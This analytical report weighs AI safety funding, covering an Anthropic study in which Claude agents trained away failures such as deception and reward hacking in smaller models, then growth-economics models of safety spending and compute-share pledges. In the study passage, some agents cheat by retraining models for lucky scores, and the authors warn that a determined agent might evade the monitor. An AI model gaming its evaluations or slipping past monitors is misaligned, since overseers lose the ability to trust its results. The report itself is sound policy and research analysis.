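In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a direct test of whether AI can do alignment research. In it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the job of correcting ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models made by other developers. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

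For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. A separate copy of Claude then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. An evaluator then tested the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed on each. It combined these shares so that a method scored zero overall if any benchmark failed to improve. The agents shared their results, so they could build on each other's methods.

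For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model. Methods also continued to work on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and in almost all of the simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. The deadline model depends on safety research lasting from one generation of models to the next, and these results are some evidence that it does. But even the largest models tested were far smaller than frontier systems.

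Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and up to eight hours to develop a method. The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human ideas closed 20 percent.

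However, the researchers couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 scored ones and probably benefited from some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing what to measure and refining the methods that agents find. Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no difference to their results.

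An agent still cost far less than a researcher, at about $4 an hour to run compared with $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the chips used for training, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. For this kind of problem, a donor's money can now buy many more attempts than it could when people had to make each one.

The fixes had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. All the winning methods lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, most of them from agents that retrained the same model to get a higher score by chance, but none of the flagged methods became a reported result.

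In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This test is closer to what a lab would need if it wanted each model to help align the next. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, though, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

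### Would the help arrive in time?

The study shows that capable AI models can make one part of safety research cheaper, but the same models can speed up capabilities research, so it doesn't show that building more capable models is good for safety overall. In both the deadline and contest models, tools that make safety and capabilities research each ten times as productive have no net effect. Starting from a 50 percent chance of a good outcome in the contest model, a tenfold gain for safety and a twentyfold gain for capabilities lowers the chance to 33 percent. Swapping the two gains raises it to 67 percent.

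If AI assistance increases capabilities and safety research by the same percentage, the ratio between them doesn't change. In Gan's scenario, a lab uses 50 percent of its computing power for capabilities research and 5 percent for safety. Capabilities would get ten times as much of the increase, but the ratio would stay at ten to one. So people who expect capabilities to benefit more can't establish that just by pointing out, as they sometimes do, that labs devote most of their research effort to capabilities. Safety falls further behind only if its research is harder to automate or labs give it a smaller share of the new assistance than it had of the old computing power.

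Safety research may be harder to automate. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers could already measure, and their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train. More serious failures might appear only when an AI works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Their results may also not apply to problems whose solutions are hard for people to judge, and an agent that tried harder to cheat might evade their monitor.

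The help could also come late. In Gan's scenario, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so the second half of the capability gains takes only about 3 of the 18 months. Gan places three quarters of the danger in those months. Agents could complete about 45 consecutive two-day searches in that time, which might be plenty for well-understood failures but would be very few for a failure that took weeks to observe once.

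Supporters of faster capabilities work can reply that it is needed to produce better research tools. That is an argument for more capabilities spending only if current models can't do the most important safety work and the next ones could do it before they became dangerous themselves. The models in Anthropic's study already exist, and labs could keep using them for safety research while they delayed building stronger ones. Safety research also continues during a pause in Gan's model.

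Cheaper experiments change which safety work is scarce. The agents in Chen and colleagues' main experiments needed people to decide which failures mattered and to find or build benchmarks for them, and the team checked about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. Some failures in frontier models have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. If agents can search for fixes at $4 an hour, a donor may achieve more with the next dollar by paying someone to find and measure those failures than by paying for another attempt to fix a familiar one.

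## Safety spending as a share of national income in economic growth models

AI agents may be making some safety research cheaper, but a society still has to decide how much of it to buy. Growth economists have tried to estimate the right amount by weighing what people would give up to pay for safety against their improved chance of survival. They usually express the answer as a share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year). Subtracting what the country already spends gives the shortfall, which is one of the three meanings of "neglected".

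### Trading consumption for survival

As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, while an extra year of life lets them enjoy everything they can already afford. Suppose the benefit of living for a year is 5 − 1/c, where c is consumption. A year of life is then worth four times a year's consumption when c is 1, and nine times when c is 2.

In a 2016 growth model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, a society makes a "pivot to safety" as it gets richer, accepting slower growth for better odds of survival (Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). The pivot is larger when the value of extra consumption falls faster as income rises. Clancy sees signs of this pivot in rich countries, such as health's rising share of research budgets, but the evidence is correlational and doesn't concern AI.

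Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to AI. A person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition:

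u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is what the person loses by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is what that dollar adds to their expected future. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones fills in the right side with three numbers:

- **Effectiveness: 0.01.** If everyone spends 1 percent more on safety, the risk falls by 0.01 percent of its current level.
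- **Risk: 1 percent.** This is the chance of extinction over the next two decades. Jones also cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.
- **Value of life: 180.** US agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000.

The product is 0.018, so safety should receive about 1.8 percent of GDP. At that level, each person spends about $1,000. Spending 1 percent more costs them $10 and lowers their chance of dying by one in a million, which is also worth $10 if a life is worth $10 million.

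Jones calls the 1.8 percent a lower bound, but he puts question marks beside the effectiveness and risk figures in his equation. In his January 2025 draft he wrote that spending at least this much was "likely optimal", and by March he had changed this to "could be optimal". The effectiveness figure is not a measurement, but it is close to the 0.014 implied by Wiblin's guess that doubling the effort on AI risk would reduce the risk by around 1 percent.

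Spending on AI capabilities doesn't appear in the equation. Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. More capabilities spending would change his answer only by changing the risk, the effectiveness of safety work or people's income.

### The average of 8 percent

The 1.8 percent comes from a shortcut that treats effectiveness and risk as fixed. In his full model, Jones lets both change with spending:

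δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Jones sets δ₀, the risk without any safety spending, at 1 percent for the next decade. He sets φ, the largest fraction of that risk that spending can remove, at one half. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones chooses α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. With these baseline values, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

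The result changes a lot with the assumptions. It falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. If people also care about one future generation the size of the present one, it rises to 29.5 percent.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Spending a year's GDP on safety eliminated between 0 and 99 percent of that removable risk. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in about a third of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, and a sceptic who thought safety research was mostly ineffective could choose ranges that gave a much lower average.

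### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

These results seem to depend on a mismatch between time periods. Jones assumes that people pay for safety throughout the decade, and he counts all ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but he weighs the benefit against only one year of lost consumption. In the example above, the extra $10 a year costs $100 over ten years, for a reduction in risk worth $10.

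In the full model, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP. By Jones's own estimate, even removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years' GDP.

If the full cost counts, each dollar buys a tenth as much benefit, and the shortcut gives about 0.18 percent of GDP a year instead of 1.8 percent. In the full model, the first dollar spent on safety brings about 42 cents of benefit, so the best choice at the baseline is to spend nothing. The 8.1 percent average would also fall.

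A higher risk can still justify large budgets after this correction. If the risk is 10 percent, as Hilton estimates, rather than 1 percent, the tenfold increase in risk cancels the tenfold increase in cost, and the full model again gives 15.8 percent. But Jones's claim that even a 1 percent risk justifies such spending looks much weaker.

### The $100 billion figure

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who has extended Jones's model, says it implies US safety spending of about $100 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of GDP, "at the absolute minimum". This doesn't match Jones's paper, whose figures are 1.8 percent and an average of 8.1 percent. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025; an OOM is a factor of ten) equates 1 percent of US GDP with $290 billion, which makes Jones's figures $522 billion and about $2.3 trillion.

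The lowest recommendation in Jones's simulations is zero. The 0.3 percent he mentions is the approximate death rate from COVID-19, which he uses to argue that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a risk of that size. The shortcut gives about $52 billion a year when all ten years of cost are counted. The $100 billion figure is closer to this corrected figure than to the published one, but that seems to be a coincidence.

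Impatient_Longtermist's own conversion has a slip too. The post puts 8 percent of GDP at $1.5 trillion, which is only about 5 percent.

The forum writer's extension adds concern for other people, using foreign aid budgets to estimate how much countries will pay to save strangers. This raises the recommendation from Jones's 1.8 percent of GDP to 4 percent. Because the extension starts from Jones's figure, it presumably has the same problem with time.

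### What a share of GDP measures

Dividing safety spending by GDP gives the share of its income that a society gives up for safety. The broader estimate of $564 million a year is about 0.002 percent of US GDP, and the true share is lower because people in other countries pay for some of the work. If the economy grew by 3 percent while the safety budget stayed the same, the share would fall, even if the risk and the available research projects hadn't changed.

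The same safety budget can also look small as a share of GDP but large relative to capabilities spending. Jones's target of 1.8 percent of US GDP would give safety nearly 11 times the $48.5 billion that Benaich's comparison implies for the AI labs. By the relative measure, safety would stop being neglected long before it reached that target.

The field couldn't absorb $522 billion soon. At $1 million per person, including computing power, that would pay for more than half a million people, while 80,000 Hours thinks a few thousand now work on major AI risks. Jones's model doesn't limit how fast a field can hire or train people. A society that accepted his target might still do best by expanding safety research gradually, and it couldn't tell from the shortfall how much spending to add in the first year.

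### When growth itself creates risk

In Jones's 2025 model, income doesn't affect the initial risk. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead assumes that consumption and the technologies behind it create danger, while safety work reduces it. His hazard rate (the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet) is:

δₜ = δ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

C is the world's total consumption, H is its total safety effort, and the δ on the right is a constant. A 1 percent increase in consumption raises the hazard by ε percent, and a 1 percent increase in safety effort lowers it by β percent.

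Suppose consumption is 100 units, safety effort is 1 unit and the hazard is 0.1 percent a year. With ε = 0.6 and β = 0.4, doubling both consumption and safety effort multiplies the hazard by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. After ten doublings, consumption is still 100 times safety effort, but the hazard has risen to 0.4 percent a year. With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.6, it instead falls to 0.025 percent. A constant ratio keeps the hazard constant only if ε and β are equal, which Aschenbrenner calls a "knife-edge" assumption.

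To keep the hazard at 0.1 percent with the original exponents, safety effort has to grow by a factor of 2.8 each time consumption doubles, so any fixed share for safety would eventually be too small.

In this formula, one extra unit of safety effort lowers the hazard by β × δₜ/Hₜ. Dividing by Hₜ accounts for absolute neglectedness, and consumption matters only through its effect on the hazard. Suppose consumption stands in for AI capabilities and quadruples while safety effort doubles, as in this report's opening example. With ε = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the next unit of safety effort then has 87 percent of its earlier effect on the hazard. The absolute measure alone would put this at 50 percent, and the relative measure at 200 percent. For the relative measure to be right in general, ε would have to be 1 and β close to zero, in which case safety effort would barely reduce the hazard.

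In Aschenbrenner's model, safety's share grows as people get richer, because they value survival more and move workers and scientists into safety. The hazard can therefore rise at first and fall later. If safety lowers the hazard at least as strongly as consumption raises it, and the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the share of people working on consumption shrinks towards zero, though better technology keeps consumption growing. But if the hazard rises too steeply with the size of the economy and research becomes less productive too quickly, catastrophe is eventually unavoidable.

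The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties the most worrying risks to consumption, when technological growth plausibly drives them. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the model gives no strong reason to expect the risks to fall without the link to consumption. The objection is serious for AI because a lab can train a dangerous AI model before the public consumes anything it produces, so a society could limit its consumption and still face the same danger.

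### Faster growth and a different safety term

Aschenbrenner later revised the paper with the economist Philip Trammell. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up technology across all sectors tends to lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to pay for safety.

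The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* is more qualified. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Stagnation isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. Below the risk-minimising rate, faster growth both increases consumption and reduces total risk.

The newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from this version that distinguishes state risk, which comes from remaining at a dangerous level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one. If a dangerous stage lasts 100 years and carries a state risk of 0.2 percent a year, the total chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent, and passing through the stage twice as fast lowers it to 10 percent. But if the danger comes from experiments, and doing them twice as fast makes each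 year four times as dangerous, a 10 percent total risk rises to 19 percent.

Neither case shows what happens if only AI capabilities speed up. The 2024 argument concerns growth in all sectors, including safety. Extra spending on capabilities could still increase total risk if safety research doesn't keep up.

The revised model also changes how safety spending works. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain in a footnote that Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace the amount of safety effort, H, with the share of output that society withholds from consumption to reduce risk. If x is the share it doesn't withhold, the hazard in Growiec and Prettner's notation is:

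m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β

This makes a large difference when the field is tiny. Suppose safety's share doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 percent of output and C doesn't change. In the 2019 formula, with β = 0.4, the hazard falls by 24 percent. In the new formula, x falls only from 0.99999 to 0.99998, and even with β = 10 the hazard falls by just 0.01 percent. The field is equally neglected in both cases, but the first dollars are extremely valuable only under the 2019 formula.

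### How much would society pay to avoid doom?

Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption a "benevolent social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who acts for everyone, would give up every year, forever, to remove the existential risk from AI. They compare a future in which advanced AI is certainly safe with one in which it might cause extinction.

In one of the main examples, AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Even when the risks are much smaller, with a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption in every case considered.

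Growiec and Prettner compare these figures with Hilton's 2022 estimates of the safety field's workforce and budget. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal" and that safety spending is "tiny even when compared to research spending of the AI industry alone". They acknowledge that the number of safety researchers has surely grown since 2022, but say the number of capabilities researchers has too.

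These models don't use the AI industry's spending to calculate how much to spend on safety. If AI companies spent ten times as much on research but the risk and the growth rate stayed the same, the planner would spend the same amount on safety. Comparing the two budgets does suggest that the industry could afford more safety work, but a safety budget that is too small would still be too small if the industry's budget were also small.

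A more serious gap is that the planner pays for a guarantee of safety, which nobody offers. Real safety research might lower the risk from 10 percent to 9.99 percent. By Growiec and Prettner's formula, the planner would pay about 0.2 percent of consumption a year for that reduction, or roughly $39 billion in the United States. That is large enough to make underinvestment plausible, but the formula doesn't estimate how much research the reduction would take.

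The results also depend heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with the parameter θ. With θ = 1, the planner would develop AI even at a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction. With θ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the highest risk the planner would accept is 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper gives this figure as 0.0028 percent, apparently by mistake.) With θ = 2, it is about 0.001 percent.

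### From a shortfall to a priority

If one of these models is right, a large shortfall means society should spend more on safety. It doesn't mean the next dollar does more good there than in a field with a smaller shortfall, and Jones's results include a counterexample. The table compares the recommended budget with the value of the first safety dollar, calculated from his formula as a multiple of its baseline value.

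| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP | Value of the first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 1 |
| Twice the initial risk | 23.2% | 2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, not 50% | 12.5% | 2.3 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of it | 7.2% | 0.3 |

When spending is more effective, the recommended budget is *smaller* than at the baseline, because less money is enough to remove most of the risk. The first dollar is nevertheless more than twice as valuable. A donor who ranked problems by their shortfalls would put the baseline case ahead of the more effective one and would be wrong. (The same shares and multiples hold if all ten years of cost count and the initial risk is ten times higher.)

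How returns change as spending grows can matter even more. If the risk is 10 percent, everyone in the world faces it and the costs of all ten years are counted, Jones's shortcut gives a budget of 1.8 percent of GDP and his full model gives 15.8 percent. If the shortcut's effectiveness figure also holds at today's spending of $564 million a year, raising that budget by 1 percent for ten years costs $56 million and saves 80,000 lives on average, or about $700 per life. In the full model, the next dollar saves lives at about $105,000 each. The full model implies a larger spending shortfall, but also a cost per life saved that is about 150 times higher.

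A common estimate is that the charities GiveWell recommends save a life for $5,000. AI safety would save lives at a seventh of that cost under the shortcut and at 21 times that cost under the full model. A government that pays up to $10 million to save a life should fund safety under either, but a donor should do so only under the shortcut. The forum writer who extended Jones's model accepts this and says that highly altruistic people should pay for whatever saves lives most cheaply.

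Gilson (2026) reports Jones saying that he can't give the exact right number, and in the abstract of his published chapter, Jones makes the case for spending 5 percent of GDP conditional on "the effectiveness of such investment". Nobody has measured that effectiveness. Chen and colleagues measured how much a training method reduced deception in a small model and what the agents cost to run, but using their result in Jones's equation would require knowing how much a reduction in deception in such tests lowers the chance of extinction.

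## Proposals to fix safety's share of research budgets or computing power

Growth models express the right safety budget as a share of GDP. Others have proposed setting it as a share of the AI industry's own resources, which would fix the ratio of capabilities to safety work by rule. In 2023, OpenAI pledged part of its computing power to safety. In 2024, a group of prominent researchers called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, and in 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop, suggested minimum shares of computing power.

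Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on research, with $50 million going to safety and the rest to capabilities. If a rule required a third of research spending to go to safety, the lab could comply by raising safety spending to $475 million and leaving capabilities alone, by moving $283 million from capabilities to safety, or by cutting capabilities to $100 million and leaving safety alone. Safety's share would be the same in each case, but its budget would be $475 million, $333 million or $50 million. A dollar target of $333 million for safety would rule out the last option.

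If the lab's research budget later triples, the share target rises to $1 billion, while the dollar target stays at $333 million, by then only 11 percent of the budget. A share target therefore grows with the industry without anyone renegotiating it.

Letting labs comply by cutting capabilities spending makes sense if that spending brings the danger closer. In the deadline model, danger arrives after a fixed total of capabilities spending. If every lab followed the one-third rule, safety spending would equal half of that total by the time danger arrived, however the labs complied.

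### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that a new team would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, would lead the team. The company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

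OpenAI pledged a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not of what it would acquire later. Leike described the pledge the same way on the AXRP episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) and gave mid-2027 as the deadline. Other people soon dropped the qualification. Introducing an interview with Leike for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources.

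OpenAI gave no calculation behind the 20 percent, but its plan would need a lot of computing power. It wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and run it on a vast scale. It also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods would catch them. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

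The amount of computing power promised depends on how one reads the pledge. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. For illustration, the table uses a total of 1,500 units of computing power for OpenAI over the four years, starting at 100 units in the first year and doubling each year.

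| Reading of the pledge | Safety's computing power over four years | Share of all OpenAI's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of everything OpenAI has, as it grows | 300 units | 20% |
| 20 percent of the 2023 amount, every year | 80 units | 5.3% |
| 5 percent of the 2023 amount every year, or the same total mostly in the fourth year | 20 units | 1.3% |

The pledge's wording fits only the last two rows. OpenAI expressed the pledge as a share of a total that stopped growing in July 2023, so it works like a fixed amount.

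The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that its computing power had never come close to the promised 20 percent. The team's allocation came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between reviews.

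Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. A donor can learn more about marginal value from this than from a spending ratio, because it suggests the team had experiments it wanted to run and couldn't.

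Two months later, the Office of Senator Schatz (2024) published a letter in which five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was spending on safety research. OpenAI said it would keep its promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It also told the senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment the same way in a post that appears in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

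The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's account, because OpenAI said then that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligent AI, and described its work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models as additional. If "safety efforts" across the company include that additional work, the pledge became easier to meet in 2024.

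If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI didn't give the Superalignment team the 20 percent. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is providing that share across the company, and on the most lenient reading it has until July 2027 to provide most of the total. Leaving most of it to the end could fit the original plan, since OpenAI would need the most computing power after building an automated researcher. However, critics point out that OpenAI gave the team no schedule for receiving the computing power.

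### One third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. That budget includes researchers' salaries as well as chips, but not the cost of serving customers. The minimum safety spending would rise as the budget grew.

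Bengio and colleagues supported the call with an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety, and described a third of the budget as comparable to funding for capabilities. The two are comparable only if about another third goes to work that is neither. If all the rest goes to capabilities, safety gets half as much. Either way, the proposed share reflects a judgment about how high a priority safety should have, not an estimate of what the necessary research would cost.

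"Ethical use" also covers more than severe harm. If half of the third paid for work on fairness and privacy, research on severe harm would receive a sixth of the budget, or a quarter of what capabilities received.

The labs are probably still far from this target. Based on Olson's count of safety staff and the earlier illustrative costs, they spend about 1.5 percent of their research budgets on safety. To reach a third without increasing their total research budgets, they would have to spend about $8.2 billion a year on safety, 22 times the current estimate.

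According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic has since moved dozens of its technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will join them. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next advanced model by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. The staff moves increase safety work and the delay slows capabilities work, so both shift the ratio of safety to capabilities work towards what Bengio and colleagues wanted.

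### Minimum shares of computing power

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" the automation of AI research. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several ways to do this through US law. One would require each leading company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and to devote at least 25 percent to safety research that it publishes or to non-profits that work on AI safety.

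That leaves at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. These percentages are shares of all of a company's computing power, including what it uses for customers. Safety would get at least five sixths of the 30 percent that remains for research.

The AI Futures Project presents both numbers as examples. The 70 percent minimum is meant to let companies keep earning money while they do less capabilities research, and the 25 percent minimum directs much of the freed computing power to safety. Either minimum could slow capabilities on its own if it were high enough, but the project thinks the combination balances feasibility and safety better.

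It is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its team members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, it recommends a trial with a minimum safety share of roughly 5 to 20 percent.

If a lab started with the split in Gan's scenario, the proposed minimums would cut capabilities research from 50 percent of its computing power to 5 percent and raise safety research from 5 percent to 25 percent. But if the lab's total computing power then doubled every year, after about 3.3 years a 5 percent share would give capabilities research as much computing power as it had at the start.

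Some safety research also improves capabilities. When the AI Futures Project simulated the effect of the minimums, it assumed that the 25 percent reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capabilities. The proposal has not become law.

### The three targets compared

| Target | What it is a share of | Ratio of safety to capabilities |
|---|---|---|
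| OpenAI: 20 percent | Computing power secured by July 2023 | Unknown |
| Bengio and colleagues: at least one third | AI research and development budgets | At least 1 to 2, if the rest goes to capabilities |
| AI Futures Project: at least 25 percent, with 70 percent for customers | All of a company's computing power | At least 5 to 1, or 2.5 to 1 if capabilities also include the assumed side benefits of safety research |

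Converting OpenAI's pledge into a ratio of safety to capabilities requires knowing how the company used the rest of its computing power. The ratio would have been 1 to 4 if the other 80 percent of the 2023 amount had all gone to capabilities, but 1 to 1 if three quarters of that 80 percent had gone to serving customers and the rest to capabilities. Any computing power that OpenAI acquired later and used for capabilities would lower both ratios.

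A target for computing power can be harder to meet than one for budgets. In the earlier example of a lab with 100 safety researchers, safety has 9 percent of the researchers, 1.8 percent of the spending and only 1 percent of the computing power. Giving each safety researcher as much computing power as a capabilities researcher would raise safety's share of computing power to 9 percent, still far below 25 percent. All three targets would also require a large change in spending, since recent estimates put spending on capabilities at 43 to well over 1,000 times spending on safety.

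### What counts as safety work?

A company can also meet a target, whether set as a share or in dollars, by relabelling what it already does. The lab with a $1 billion research budget could reach one third by reclassifying $283 million of its work on reliability, cybersecurity and learning from human feedback as safety, without changing what its researchers do.

Some cases are hard to classify even in good faith. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that uses AI monitors to watch for dangerous behaviour by its most capable models, and estimated that the monitoring could add 20 percent to the computing power used to run those models. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this doesn't mean OpenAI devotes 20 percent of its chips or budget to alignment. If a company monitored half of its computing work at that 20 percent rate, the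 monitors would use about 9 percent of its total computing power, including the power added for monitoring.

Monitoring might prevent a lot of harm, and it would probably count among Altman's "safety efforts across the entire company". But it isn't research into aligning superintelligent AI. It also grows automatically when a company runs more AI agents to improve its models, so safety spending could rise just because capabilities work had grown.

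The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more about the work than the regulator does and most of it is probably a mixture of both. The project would have auditors mainly check that companies publish the code and results. A company that used computing power reserved for safety on capabilities research would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

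Researchers who have to publish their work, however, might avoid testing a company's newest algorithms for fear of revealing them, which would make their findings less relevant to the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals how a model is built, and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities, and would rise once the rules seemed to be producing safety progress.

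These rules remove much of the reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research, but companies may still be tempted to do low-effort or pointless safety research. A company could meet its minimum by repeating a large experiment many times and publishing every result. Letting companies donate computing power to non-profits would help, because the non-profits would have their own reasons to use it well.

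A company could also get around the minimum for customers by selling an outside firm access to its model, having that firm use the model to produce training data, and buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

Someone would have to check from inside the companies that safety was getting its fixed share. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, that give them some access to its models, source code, training data and staff. The blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports.

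The initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, not on how OpenAI divides its computing power. An assessor with access to OpenAI's quarterly allocations could probably settle most of the dispute over the 20 percent pledge, but OpenAI would first have to specify which computing power and which safety work the pledge referred to.

### Is there enough useful work to fund?

A share target can require more safety research than the field can do well. At $1 million per person, $8.2 billion a year would pay for 8,200 people, probably more than the whole field has now. The target would also rise whenever the labs' research budgets did, even if nobody had thought of more good projects.

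OpenAI answered in 2023 that automated researchers would turn computing power into safety research. But Chen and colleagues' agents still needed people to choose and measure the failures, which extra computing power wouldn't change. The AI Futures Project points out that some safety research needs a lot of computing power, and that companies can also use it to monitor their models better. Its proposal would also start gradually, giving companies time to find worthwhile projects.

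If the labs met the one-third target, the broader estimate of safety spending would rise from $564 million to about $8.4 billion a year. Under logarithmic returns, a donor's next dollar would then achieve about 7 percent of what it does now, provided the labs did the work the donor would otherwise have funded. A donor might therefore do more good by campaigning for the target than by funding research directly. A campaign with a 1 percent chance of success would move $78 million a year into safety on average, although some of that money would probably go to weak projects or ones relabelled as safety.

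### Moving resources only when the risk is high

A fixed share doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. A company whose models could barely write a working program would have to devote the same 25 percent to safety as one whose models could hack into a bank. In Aschenbrenner's formula, a constant ratio of safety effort to consumption keeps the risk constant only in a special case.

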